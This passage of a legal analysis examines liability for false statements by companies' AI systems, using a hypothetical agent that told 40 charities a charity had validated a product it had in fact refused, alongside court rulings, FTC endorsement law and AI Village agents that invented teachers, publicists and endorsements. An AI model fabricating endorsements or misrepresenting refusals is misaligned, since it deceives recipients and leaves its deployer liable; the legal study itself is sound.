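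All this assumes the three customers were among the 40 charities that received the false statement. The other 160 received emails that did not mention Harbour Relief's supposed support. If all three customers were among those 160, Larkspur could keep their contracts without ratifying the false statement. But it would still have sent the 40 emails, and Harbour Relief would still have its own complaint.

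## Court rulings on false statements by companies' AI systems

Courts have begun to decide whether companies are liable for false statements that their AI systems generate. The closest rulings concern chatbot answers or AI answers shown above search results, and none involves a sales email or an invented endorsement quite like Harbour Relief's. Two German courts and a Canadian tribunal held the company responsible without asking whether anyone there knew the statement was false. Under American defamation law, liability depends on fault. OpenAI won one defamation case, and Google has failed to get another dismissed.

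### The clinic's chatbot in Hamm

Aesthetify, a German company that sells Botox and similar beauty treatments, ran a chatbot on its website to answer visitors' questions and book appointments. Its two managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors but not specialists in plastic surgery, a title that requires recognized further training and an examination. On April 3, 2025, in reply to a direct question, the chatbot stated that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Like Larkspur's agent, the chatbot claimed outside recognition that nobody had given.

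A week later, the consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off, admitted the error and had the software changed. The new version was instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter kept the word out of its answers. But Aesthetify refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the false statements reappeared, so the association sued under Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, which forbids misleading commercial acts.

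Aesthetify's main defense was that the answers were not its own conduct. It argued that the chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decided what any single answer would say. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. Aesthetify said the outside firm that built the chatbot had trained it only on Aesthetify's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false titles.

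On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm found for the association on every point. According to Härting, a German law firm, the decisive question was whether Aesthetify was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. The court thought Aesthetify had proved its influence by easily stopping the false answers once it tried. The court assumed for the sake of argument that Aesthetify had not controlled individual answers, but considered this irrelevant because Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and had set its limits. The outside firm's role did not excuse Aesthetify, because the Act also makes businesses responsible for their contractors.

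The court relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers. The Federal Court had treated the software's output as an act of the company behind it. That program combined passages that people had written in advance, whereas a chatbot may compose its own. The Hamm court acknowledged this difference but considered it legally irrelevant because no person decided on the individual output in either case. This is probably the most debatable step in the judgment, since Aesthetify could not have read every possible answer, whereas the contract software company could have read every passage its program might use. The argument from the repair has a similar weakness, because filtering out one word shows that a company can suppress an error it knows about, but is weaker evidence about errors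 nobody has seen yet.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three statements. Each future violation could lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the company's managing directors. Aesthetify also had to pay the association €260 for the warning letter and bear the costs of the case. Repairing the software did not prevent the injunction, because German courts presume that an unlawful statement may recur until the company signs a binding undertaking.

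The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution of a chatbot's false statements raised new legal questions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the case one of the first signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to fixed website text.

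### The European rules behind the judgment

The German Act implements the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers dealings between businesses and consumers. The directive forbids statements that deceive or are likely to deceive the average consumer and are likely to lead to a decision, such as a purchase, that the consumer would not otherwise have made. The subjects it lists for such statements include a trader's qualifications (which cover the specialist titles), its affiliations and connections, and any sponsorship or approval of the trader or its product.

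An annex to the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove that they would affect a consumer's decision. The fourth is falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorized a trader or a product. If Larkspur had sold its tool to German households, the statement that Harbour Relief had "validated" it would probably fall under this ban. It is less certain that the ban would cover the statement that Harbour Relief was "deploying" it, because an organization can use a product without approving it.

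Larkspur wrote to charities, though, and an organization is not a consumer under the directive, so the absolute ban would not apply to its emails even if it had sent them to Germany. The general German rule against misleading commercial acts would apply, because it also protects "other market participants". A separate EU directive covers misleading advertising to businesses. Under the German rule, a claimant would have to show that the claim of Harbour Relief's support was likely to influence a charity's decision. That should not be difficult, since the agent presumably included the claim because it was persuasive.

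The directive requires EU countries to let courts stop a misleading practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. The Hamm court therefore did not have to consider what anyone at Aesthetify knew, and no patient had to show that the chatbot had misled them. Damages under the German Act, however, require intention or negligence. The judgment strongly supports treating an AI system's statement as the company's own, but is much weaker support for a claim for damages.

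### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduction after their trip. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the same website that said the opposite. Moffatt booked a full fare and applied for the reduction later, but the airline refused. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link in its answer.

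Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation, which in Canada requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. He based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, according to paragraphs of the decision reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024).

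Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers described the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website", in a passage that Low (2024) singled out for other legal scholars in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. This description is the instrument theory in its simplest form. Air Canada was already responsible for its web pages, and making a page interactive did not change that.

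Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He inferred this mainly from the chatbot's wrong answer, and did not say how much testing would have been enough. The standard was formally negligence, but it will be hard to distinguish from strict liability when a company offers no evidence about its precautions. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or a total of 812.02 with interest and fees, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm.

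### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google displays AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. In February 2026, two related Munich publishers complained to Google about the overviews shown for a search combining their brand name with the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested this search. The overviews answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. They also linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. One source, a law firm's warning about those companies, did not mention the publishers.

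On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of these statements (LG München I, 2026). The court based its order on the publishers' right to their business reputation, which German courts derive from the constitution and enforce through the Civil Code. An injunction under this right does not require fault.

Google argued that it was only showing other people's information. German courts generally hold a search engine liable for its results only after someone has told it about an obvious violation, because nobody can expect it to check the whole internet. But the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, because the AI had evaluated the results, presented them in its own words and order, and added claims that none of the linked pages contained. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages over statements the owners had never made,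 so if Google was not liable, often nobody would be. Google could also compare an overview with the pages it drew on. The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not made the comparison.

Two parts of the ruling concern allegedly false claims of connection. The court barred the claim that the publishers were linked to the other companies, because it was a factual claim and a sworn statement supported the publishers' denial. The court refused to bar the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. Working with a debt collector is not damaging in itself, so the publishers had to show that the claim was untrue, and their sworn statement did not address it.

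Harbour Relief would face the same burden, since testing a benefits-screening tool is not disreputable, but it could easily meet that burden with its written refusal. Showing harm would be harder. The false link in the Munich case was harmful because it was to companies with a bad reputation, while Larkspur's agent invented a flattering link. Harbour Relief would have to argue that attaching its name to a product it had turned down harms its standing anyway.

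The court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. An overview does not express anyone's convictions, and the court saw it mainly as part of Google's business.

The order is an interim injunction with the same maximum penalty as in Hamm, €250,000 per violation, and Google had to pay most of the costs. By then, the search produced different overviews, one of which warned readers not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company. The court still granted the injunction because Google had signed no undertaking and could not rule out that the old statements would return. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal.

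### Two American defamation cases

In the United States, the best-known cases about false AI statements are defamation cases, in which the plaintiff must normally prove fault. A public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI over an answer that ChatGPT gave a journalist in May 2023. The journalist had asked it to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, at first let the case continue. On May 19, 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

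The judge had several reasons, which Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, stresses were independent of each other. The first was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ABA Journal reports that she also found neither negligence nor actual malice. Walters had argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes makes things up. The judge wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, and Walters had none.

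Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further against Google, though his case is still at an early stage. His complaint lists 22 statements by Google's AI systems between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of rape and had a criminal record. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, denied Google's motion to dismiss the case in Delaware on July 24, 2026. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In Delaware the plaintiff then only has to show that success is possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. Volokh and Bambauer, two law professors who discussed the case, call Delaware's rules unusually permissive.

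Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements and had not alleged enough to show actual malice. Starbuck's reply relied partly on Google's own chatbot, which had supposedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its engineers had deliberately biased it against people like him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a "sensational" theory of actual malice, a word Adams also used. Adams declined to dismiss the theory before seeing any evidence, since the chatbot might conceivably understand its own design. The chatbot's statements are still poor evidence, because a chatbot that invents criminal convictions can also invent an account of how it was programmed.

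The notices Starbuck sent are more relevant to Larkspur. He complained publicly to Google about an earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025. Adams thought it possible that the people responsible for the AI's output had read those letters and done nothing while the statements continued. If Starbuck proves this, he will have shown that a person knew, which Walters could not do. The second letter arrived on August 12, two days before the first statement he is suing over, so Google may argue that it had little time to act. The case now moves to the exchange of evidence.

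Defamation would usually be the wrong claim for Harbour Relief, because saying that a charity uses a product seldom makes people think less of the charity. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, publishers instead used the Lanham Act to challenge articles that an AI system had invented under their names. The defamation cases are still useful because they address the effect of a warning and what a company must know to be liable, which could also matter under other laws.

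### Warnings, and readers who could have checked

Companies in these cases often argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. Aesthetify added that visitors would look at the directors' accurate profiles on its website anyway. The Hamm court found no evidence that consumers generally distrust chatbots. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

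Google made much the same argument in Munich, where readers could click through to the sources. LG München I replied that a speaker remains liable even if readers could find the truth through further research. It compared the overviews with magazine covers. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article inside contradicts it, because many people read only the headline. The overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The correct answer was also one click away in the Canadian case, but Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Rivers did not expect Moffatt to check one part of the airline's website against another.

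Warnings clearly helped the defendant only in Walters, where the circumstances were favorable. According to the order, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be wrong. The journalist had chosen to use the tool and had asked about a court document he could read himself. Google relied on Walters in the Starbuck case, without success so far. Adams refused to assume that Google's warnings had the same effect, because she did not know how they were worded, how prominent they were or whether people who asked about Starbuck saw them. She also noted that Google had cited no case on whether a warning protects a company accused of deliberately spreading falsehoods.

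If Larkspur's emails had ended with a line saying that AI wrote them and that they might contain mistakes, that warning would have been much weaker than the ones in Walters. The charities did not choose to consult an AI system, and a general warning would have given them no particular reason to doubt the sentence about Harbour Relief. In 10 of the emails the claim was in the subject line, which a recipient could read without opening the message, so the Munich court's reasoning about headlines fits well. Larkspur would also have been asking the charities to believe its sales pitch while disclaiming responsibility for the pitch's content.

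Checking would also have been harder for the charities than for Moffatt, who could have found the right answer on Air Canada's own website. A charity would have had to contact Harbour Relief to verify Larkspur's claim. A careful manager might well do that before spending $5,000, and Larkspur could argue that a manager who didn't was unreasonable. The website cases give that argument little support, since similar arguments fared poorly even when checking took a single click.

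### Unpredictable output

The courts disagreed most about whether it matters that nobody could have predicted the exact statement. The Hamm court rejected unpredictability as a defense. Aesthetify had cited rules that limit a company's duty to prevent violations by third parties, such as sellers on an online marketplace. The court held that a chatbot is not a third party, so the violation was Aesthetify's own. It added that Aesthetify would have lost even under those rules. The court reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether their doctor is a specialist, and that a careful company would have realized the chatbot might invent an answer and prevented this before launch.

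The unpredictability of ChatGPT's errors helped OpenAI in Walters, because knowing that ChatGPT made errors in general did not amount to knowing that it would say something false about Walters. The two results are compatible, because the Hamm court was deciding whose statement it was and whether to stop it, while the Walters court was deciding whether the speaker was at fault.

If a claim against Larkspur requires knowledge, Larkspur would rely on Walters, and the charities would point out that Harbour Relief's refusal was already in Larkspur's system. That is better evidence than Walters had, since it concerns the statement at issue. However, Adams repeats the rule that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people in the organization responsible for the publication, and a refusal that only software has read does not obviously meet that test. Once Harbour Relief writes to a manager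 to complain, any repetition of the statement would look more like what Starbuck alleges than like what happened to Walters.

### From answers on a website to unsolicited email

A user's questions can influence what a chatbot says. Google has suggested that Starbuck obtained the chatbot's admissions with manipulative questions, and the Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question. A company normally can't use this excuse for an outreach email. Larkspur chose the goal and the type of recipient, and the agent volunteered the claim about Harbour Relief to people who hadn't asked it anything.

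A sales email is also more clearly commercial than a chatbot's answer, because selling is its only purpose. The Hamm court had to establish that the chatbot's answers served Aesthetify's business, which was easy because each answer offered an appointment. In Germany, sending advertising emails without the recipient's prior consent is generally unlawful in itself, so a company like Larkspur would face legal trouble there even if everything in its emails were true.

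It is also easier to prove who received the statement with Larkspur's emails. Starbuck may have to find people who saw the false answers about him, while Larkspur's mailbox holds copies of all 40 emails. But a copy in the sent folder does not prove that an email arrived, and most of the AI Village emails never did.

Other differences favor Larkspur. Rivers found a duty of care because Moffatt was Air Canada's customer. A charity that receives a cold email has no relationship with Larkspur yet, so the Canadian decision does not establish that Larkspur owed it the same duty. An injunction is also less useful against Larkspur than against a company whose chatbot may repeat its answer to every visitor. A court can forbid Larkspur to send the claim again, but the 40 emails have already gone out.

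The defendant's role also matters. In Walters, OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to a journalist, who decided what to do with the answer and never published the accusation. Larkspur used its AI agent to speak to charities in its own name, as Aesthetify and Air Canada used their chatbots to speak to customers. Those two cases are therefore the better comparison for a deployer. Walters is more useful to the model provider that Larkspur might try to blame.

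### How much weight the rulings bear

None of the five rulings binds an American court deciding a case like Larkspur's, though a higher court in Georgia or Delaware may one day turn one of the two American cases into a precedent for its own state. The other three can only be persuasive authority, and their value depends on how thoroughly each judge examined the point.

The Hamm judgment is the most persuasive on whom a chatbot's statement should be attributed to. The court heard full argument on this question and assumed that the chatbot was autonomous, as Aesthetify said, so its conclusion does not depend on a disputed technical fact. But no other court has considered the case so far, because consumer associations' suits of this kind start in the higher regional courts. An appeal would go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which might view the comparison with contract software differently.

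The Munich court examined Google's arguments in similar depth, but its factual findings are provisional because it ruled in interim proceedings, where sworn statements can replace full proof. One finding was that the publishers had no connection with the other companies, which Google had said it could neither confirm nor deny. The court reasoned that a company is responsible for a summary containing claims that appear in none of its sources. That reasoning depends little on the provisional facts and applies readily to an agent that reports a refusal as an endorsement.

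Moffatt v. Air Canada is the most famous of these rulings but carries the least authority. Business Law Today cautions that it does not come from a court. The dispute was over a few hundred dollars. Air Canada did not explain its main argument and, Law360 Canada reports, did not submit the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared defendant could have presented evidence of how it tested the chatbot. The decision is still a useful example of how a sensible adjudicator reacts when a company denies responsibility for its software.

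Walters is more substantial than Starbuck because it rests on evidence. But the judge gave several independent reasons, so it is uncertain whether any one of them would have been enough on different facts, for example if the journalist had believed the answer and printed it. In Starbuck, Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether the claim would succeed, so her order is a guide to procedure more than to liability. In Delaware, at least, a company that wants to rely on a warning may first have to exchange evidence with the other side, which can ask for its complaint records and internal messages. Larkspur's would include Harbour Relief's refusal.

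## When an invented endorsement is deceptive under FTC law

The courts in Hamm and Munich could order a company to stop making false statements without finding that anyone at the company knew they were false. American law has a similar rule for commercial deception in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC could act against Larkspur even if no charity complained. Only the government can enforce Section 5, so Harbour Relief and the charities need claims of their own.

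### The test for deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement and restated it in a later statement on disguised advertising (FTC, 2016). A company violates Section 5 if it makes a representation, omits information or follows a practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances. The deception must also be material, meaning it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

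The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or knew that its statement was false. Nor does it have to find a recipient who believed the statement, because the statement only has to be likely to mislead. This makes Section 5 much easier to apply to AI agents than a fraud claim. The FTC would have to show that the 40 emails were Larkspur's, which they are under the instrument theory, but it would not have to settle whether Larkspur knew about a refusal that only software had read.

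The emails meet the rest of the test fairly easily. They falsely represented that Harbour Relief had validated the tool and was deploying it. A reasonable reader of a sales email would not suspect that the sender had made up a customer. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a charity choosing a benefits screener would care whether another charity had tried it. Admitting the truth before a charity signed would not necessarily protect Larkspur, because under the same statement a deceptive first contact may violate the law even if the buyer later learns the facts.

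The FTC has long treated small businesses, not just households, as consumers, and a federal court in Illinois accepted this reading in *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008). In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The FTC had charged them with deceiving customers, presumably businesses, about an "AI-powered" marketing service called Active Listening. Larkspur wrote only to charities, but a charity that pays $5,000 a year for software is in much the same position as a small business, and the test does not depend on whether the buyer makes a profit.

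When a company directs a practice mainly at one group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. People who run charities have more reason than the general public to trust another charity's judgment of a benefits screener. Larkspur would therefore have a weak argument if it said that charity managers are experienced buyers who discount sales talk, or that some of them may know Harbour Relief well enough to doubt the claim.

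### What counts as an endorsement

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, apply Section 5 to endorsements. Although they are published in the federal regulations at 16 CFR Part 255, they are only the FTC's interpretation of the statute and carry no penalties of their own. If a company ignores them, the FTC still has to prove that a particular message violated Section 5.

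Under section 255.0, an advertisement or other marketing message for a product is an endorsement if consumers are likely to believe it reflects the opinions, findings or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The supposed endorser does not need to have agreed to anything, and an organization's name or seal can be enough. Harbour Relief is therefore an "endorser" under the Guides, even though it turned the tool down.

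The endorser does not have to exist. Since the 2023 revision, the definition has included anyone who appears to be an individual, group or institution. The FTC explained in the notice accompanying the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), that it wanted to cover people who write fake reviews, as well as supposed endorsers that do not exist. The definition would cover the teachers whom Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented in emails promoting the AI Village's puzzle game, if a business had sent those emails. It applies whether an AI agent invents a charity or misuses the name of a real one.

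A person who plainly speaks for the company is not an endorser. The Guides give the example of an announcer in a commercial for a pain remedy, whom viewers know only as the drug company's spokesperson. The Movchan Agency's fake publicists were closer to this announcer than to Harbour Relief, because journalists expect a publicist to speak for a client. Inventing a publicist may still be deceptive, but for reasons outside the Endorsement Guides.

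### Why Larkspur is liable when Harbour Relief did nothing

Under Section 255.1, advertisers are liable for misleading or unsubstantiated statements made through endorsements, and can be liable even when the endorser is not. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study of an acne treatment but withholds a larger one that found no significant improvement. The dermatologist then says that the treatment is "clinically proven" to work. The company is liable for this claim, but the dermatologist, who had no reason to know it was deceptive, is not.

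Endorsers may be liable for what they say in an endorsement, for example if they know or should know that it is deceptive. Harbour Relief is even less likely to be liable than the dermatologist, because it said nothing in Larkspur's favor and made no statement to the 40 charities.

The FTC considered whether an advertiser must have some connection to an endorser to be liable for the endorsement. The draft of the 2023 revision mentioned such a connection, and one commenter thought the phrase unnecessary because every endorsement must have a sponsoring advertiser. The FTC deleted the phrase but rejected part of the reasoning. If a company republishes a stranger's favorable review in an advertisement, it is liable for the review as an endorsement because it used the words, even though it has no connection to the reviewer. The case for liability seems at least as strong when the company invents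 the endorsement.

Under Section 255.1, intermediaries such as advertising agencies, PR firms and companies that broker reviews or manage clients' reputations may also be liable for their part in creating or disseminating endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive. The FTC narrowed its proposed reference to intermediaries after a commenter objected that it could include businesses that had taken no part in the misconduct. It also excluded companies that only provide production services. A vendor of AI outreach software could argue that it is more like those companies than like an advertising agency, but a deployer can't make that argument because it is the advertiser.

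The Guides advise advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. Larkspur had no endorser, so the sensible equivalent would be to instruct and monitor the AI agent, but Larkspur did not read any of the agent's emails. Even good monitoring is "not a safe harbor" under section 255.1, though it should reduce the number of deceptive claims and the risk that the FTC takes action.

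### "Validated", "deploying" and "in talks with"

"Validated" is the strongest claim an outreach agent might make, because it implies that Harbour Relief examined the tool and was satisfied with it. Under section 255.4, an organization's endorsement must result from a process that ensures it fairly reflects the organization's collective judgment. If the organization appears to be an expert, as a chiropractic association does when it endorses a mattress, it must also have used qualified experts or suitable existing standards to evaluate the product. In an example under section 255.3, an automobile parts manufacturer advertises that the "American Institute of Science" has approved its products. Consumers would infer from the name that the institute had tested the parts by valid scientific methods, so the claim may be deceptive if it had not.

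A charity that helps poor households could well seem expert in benefits screening, so Larkspur would still have a legal problem if a Harbour Relief employee had tried the tool for ten minutes and replied that it looked useful. That reply would be a real opinion, but it would not justify saying that Harbour Relief had validated the tool. Under section 255.1, an advertiser may not reword an endorsement in a way that distorts the endorser's opinion or experience. The rule also fits the AI Village emails that presented Heifer's refusal as a validation.

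"Deploying" is a claim about use. If an advertisement represents that the endorser uses a product, the endorser must have been a bona fide user when it gave the endorsement. The advertiser may keep running the advertisement only while it has good reason to believe that the endorser still uses the product. Harbour Relief never used Larkspur's tool, so the claim fails the first requirement. The second requirement matters more to companies whose agents work from old notes. If Harbour Relief had used the tool in 2025 and then dropped it, an agent that still described it as a user in 2026 could be making a deceptive claim.

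A true statement that an organization uses a product can still mislead people about why it does. In the FTC's example, a drug manufacturer advertises that a large hospital chose its product over competing ones. The hospital chose it because each dose came in a separate package, which the manufacturer did not offer to the public. If Harbour Relief had deployed the tool only because Larkspur gave it a free custom version, the other charities would need to know that too.

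If the agent had written that Larkspur was "in talks with" Harbour Relief, the claim would be harder to classify as an endorsement, because it describes a conversation and attributes no opinion or experience to Harbour Relief. Many readers would still infer that Harbour Relief was seriously interested, and the Guides cover implied claims as well as express ones. But the FTC would not have to prove that the claim was an endorsement, because Section 5 prohibits any material deception.

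Whether the claim was deceptive would depend on when the agent sent the email. If Harbour Relief was discussing a trial of the tool at the time, the claim was accurate. If the agent had sent one message and received no answer, "in talks" was misleading. After the refusal it was false, and changing it to "we have been in talks with Harbour Relief" would still mislead by leaving out how the talks ended. Larkspur's best defense would be that the claim was not material, since a charity might not care much about talks that had produced nothing yet. However, companies usually mention such talks to look credible, and the FTC could use that as evidence that the talks matter to buyers. Some readers might also take the phrase as a claim of affiliation, to which the FTC's Impersonation Rule could apply.

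A general warning that AI wrote the email would probably not stop an invented endorsement from being deceptive under Section 5. The FTC tested advertisements in which customers described unusually good results. Some carried a prominent notice saying "Results not typical", and others had a stronger one saying that readers were not likely to have similar results. Neither notice adequately corrected the impression that the results were typical, even though both addressed the misleading claim directly, which a general AI warning would not do.

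### Whether a private email is advertising

The Guides' definition of an endorsement includes marketing and promotional messages as well as advertisements, and the Guides do not require a public audience. Larkspur's private emails to individual charities can therefore contain endorsements even if it published no advertisement. One of the Guides' examples describes a motivational speaker who buys fake social media followers to impress potential clients. Buying followers is not an endorsement issue, but the FTC calls it deceptive to use them to mislead "potential clients, purchasers, investors, partners, or employees", or anyone else, for a commercial purpose.

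The more important limit is that the FTC can regulate only commercial speech here. To decide whether speech is commercial, the FTC traditionally uses factors from *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.*, its 1988 decision about a cigarette company's advertisement on medical research. The factors include whether the message promotes demand for a product, whether it refers to a specific product and its attributes, whether the speaker has an economic motive and whether the speaker paid to publish it. Larkspur did not buy advertising space, but every other factor indicates that the message was commercial, because the agent named Larkspur's tool, praised it and asked charities to subscribe.

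The number of emails should not change this. Larkspur sent the same claim to 40 charities, which makes its emails look like a campaign, but a single email with the same words would still be a sales pitch. The FTC is much less likely to pursue a single email, though. It would also have more trouble acting against outreach that sells nothing. In 2023, the FTC acknowledged that it cannot act against people who buy fake followers for vanity or other non-commercial purposes. The AI Village emails promoted a free benefits screener for a research project, so the project's operator would have a serious argument that the emails were not commercial speech.

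### The 2021 Notice of Penalty Offenses

A first violation of Section 5 does not normally lead to civil penalties. One exception covers companies that engage in a practice they know the FTC has already found unlawful. The finding must come from a litigated administrative case, not a settlement, but the case may have involved a different company. The FTC gives companies this knowledge by sending them a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists such practices.

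In 2021, the FTC sent a notice about endorsements to more than 700 businesses, including large retailers, consumer products companies and advertising agencies. Proskauer's *On Notice Misattributed False or Mischaracterized Endorsements* quotes the notice as prohibiting claims of a third party's endorsement "when such third party has not in fact endorsed such product". The notice also lists misrepresenting an endorser as an actual, current or recent user. Those two items cover false claims that a third party has "validated" a product or is "deploying" it.

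The notice relies on nine FTC decisions from 1941 to 1984, so the law on invented endorsements long predates AI. In one of them, *A.P.W. Paper Co.* (1944), a company sold toilet paper and paper towels under the Red Cross name and emblem. The FTC objected that buyers would think the Red Cross approved of the products. The courts later let the company keep the name if it added wording to correct that impression. This case was milder than Larkspur's because the company had used the name for decades and never explicitly claimed that the Red Cross had tested anything.

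The FTC did not review recipients' advertising before sending the notice, so receiving it did not mean that a company had done anything wrong. A small software company like Larkspur was probably not among the recipients, though the FTC could send it the notice at any time. If Larkspur had received it, the notice would prove that Larkspur knew false endorsements were illegal. Larkspur would reply that it did not know its agent was making them, and the remaining dispute would be over whether it had to know that too. No decision on the notice seems to have addressed this defense in a case where an AI agent made the false endorsements. The defense would fail for any email sent after a manager had found the false statement and let the agent continue.

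### The rule on reviews and testimonials

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (16 CFR Part 465), which took effect on October 21, 2024, allows courts to impose civil penalties without prior notice. It prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a testimonial that materially misrepresents that the person giving it exists, has used the product or had the experience described. A business also may not disseminate such a testimonial about its own product if it "knew or should have known" of the misrepresentation.

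The rule does not cover the main claim in the Larkspur emails because it applies only to testimonials by individuals. A research center asked the FTC to include testimonials by businesses and public bodies, but the FTC refused and changed "person" to "individual" throughout the draft to make the limit clear. Harbour Relief is an organization, so "Harbour Relief has validated our tool" is an endorsement under the Guides but not a testimonial under the rule.

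The only provision on endorsements by organizations, section 465.6, prohibits a business from presenting an organization or website that it controls as a source of independent reviews. FTC staff guidance gives the example of a company that creates a fake seal program and awards the seal to its own products. The provision could apply if Larkspur's agent had built a website on which an imaginary "Benefits Technology Institute" recommended the tool. It does not apply to the actual emails because Larkspur does not control Harbour Relief.

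A small change in wording could bring an email within the rule. In the AI Village, one email said that Heifer's Senior Director had tested the screener's speed. If Larkspur's agent had written that Harbour Relief's director used the tool every week, the FTC could treat this description of an individual's experience as a testimonial, although Larkspur might answer that readers would understand the director to be speaking for the charity. Saying only that the director liked the tool would probably fall outside this part of the rule, which covers false claims about experience but not opinion. Invented teachers who say they use a product in class are the clearest case, since the teachers do not exist.

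What the FTC must prove about Larkspur's knowledge also depends on how a court describes what the agent did. The ban on writing or creating a false testimonial has no knowledge requirement, so if the agent's writing is Larkspur's own, as the instrument theory implies, the FTC would not have to show that Larkspur should have known. If a court instead thought Larkspur had only disseminated text from another source, the "knew or should have known" standard would apply. In either case, the FTC Act sets a higher standard for civil penalties. The FTC would have to prove that Larkspur actually knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied this knowledge.

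The FTC chose the "knew or should have known" standard as a compromise. A consumer organization argued against any knowledge requirement, since Section 5 has none, while several businesses wanted the FTC to require actual knowledge. The FTC thought it unreasonable to hold a company liable for a testimonial it had no reason to doubt. It expects companies to notice red flags, such as a celebrity who praises a new phone in a post sent from a competitor's phone. It declined to treat the lack of a program for overseeing endorsers as proof that a company should have known.

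A review platform asked whether a business should be liable for a well-meaning "rogue employee" who obtains fake reviews to help the company, which is the problem raised that most resembles an AI agent's invention. The FTC answered that it would depend on the facts, and that a business should pay attention to red flags even though it cannot know everything its employees do. Larkspur could cite this answer and argue that failing to read the emails is not enough by itself to make it liable. But Harbour Relief's refusal was in Larkspur's own system. The FTC also wrote that a business that supplies the text of a testimonial should have a reasonable basis for believing that it is true of the person concerned. Larkspur's software supplied all of the text, and Larkspur had no basis for believing any of it.

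### AI in the FTC's cases so far

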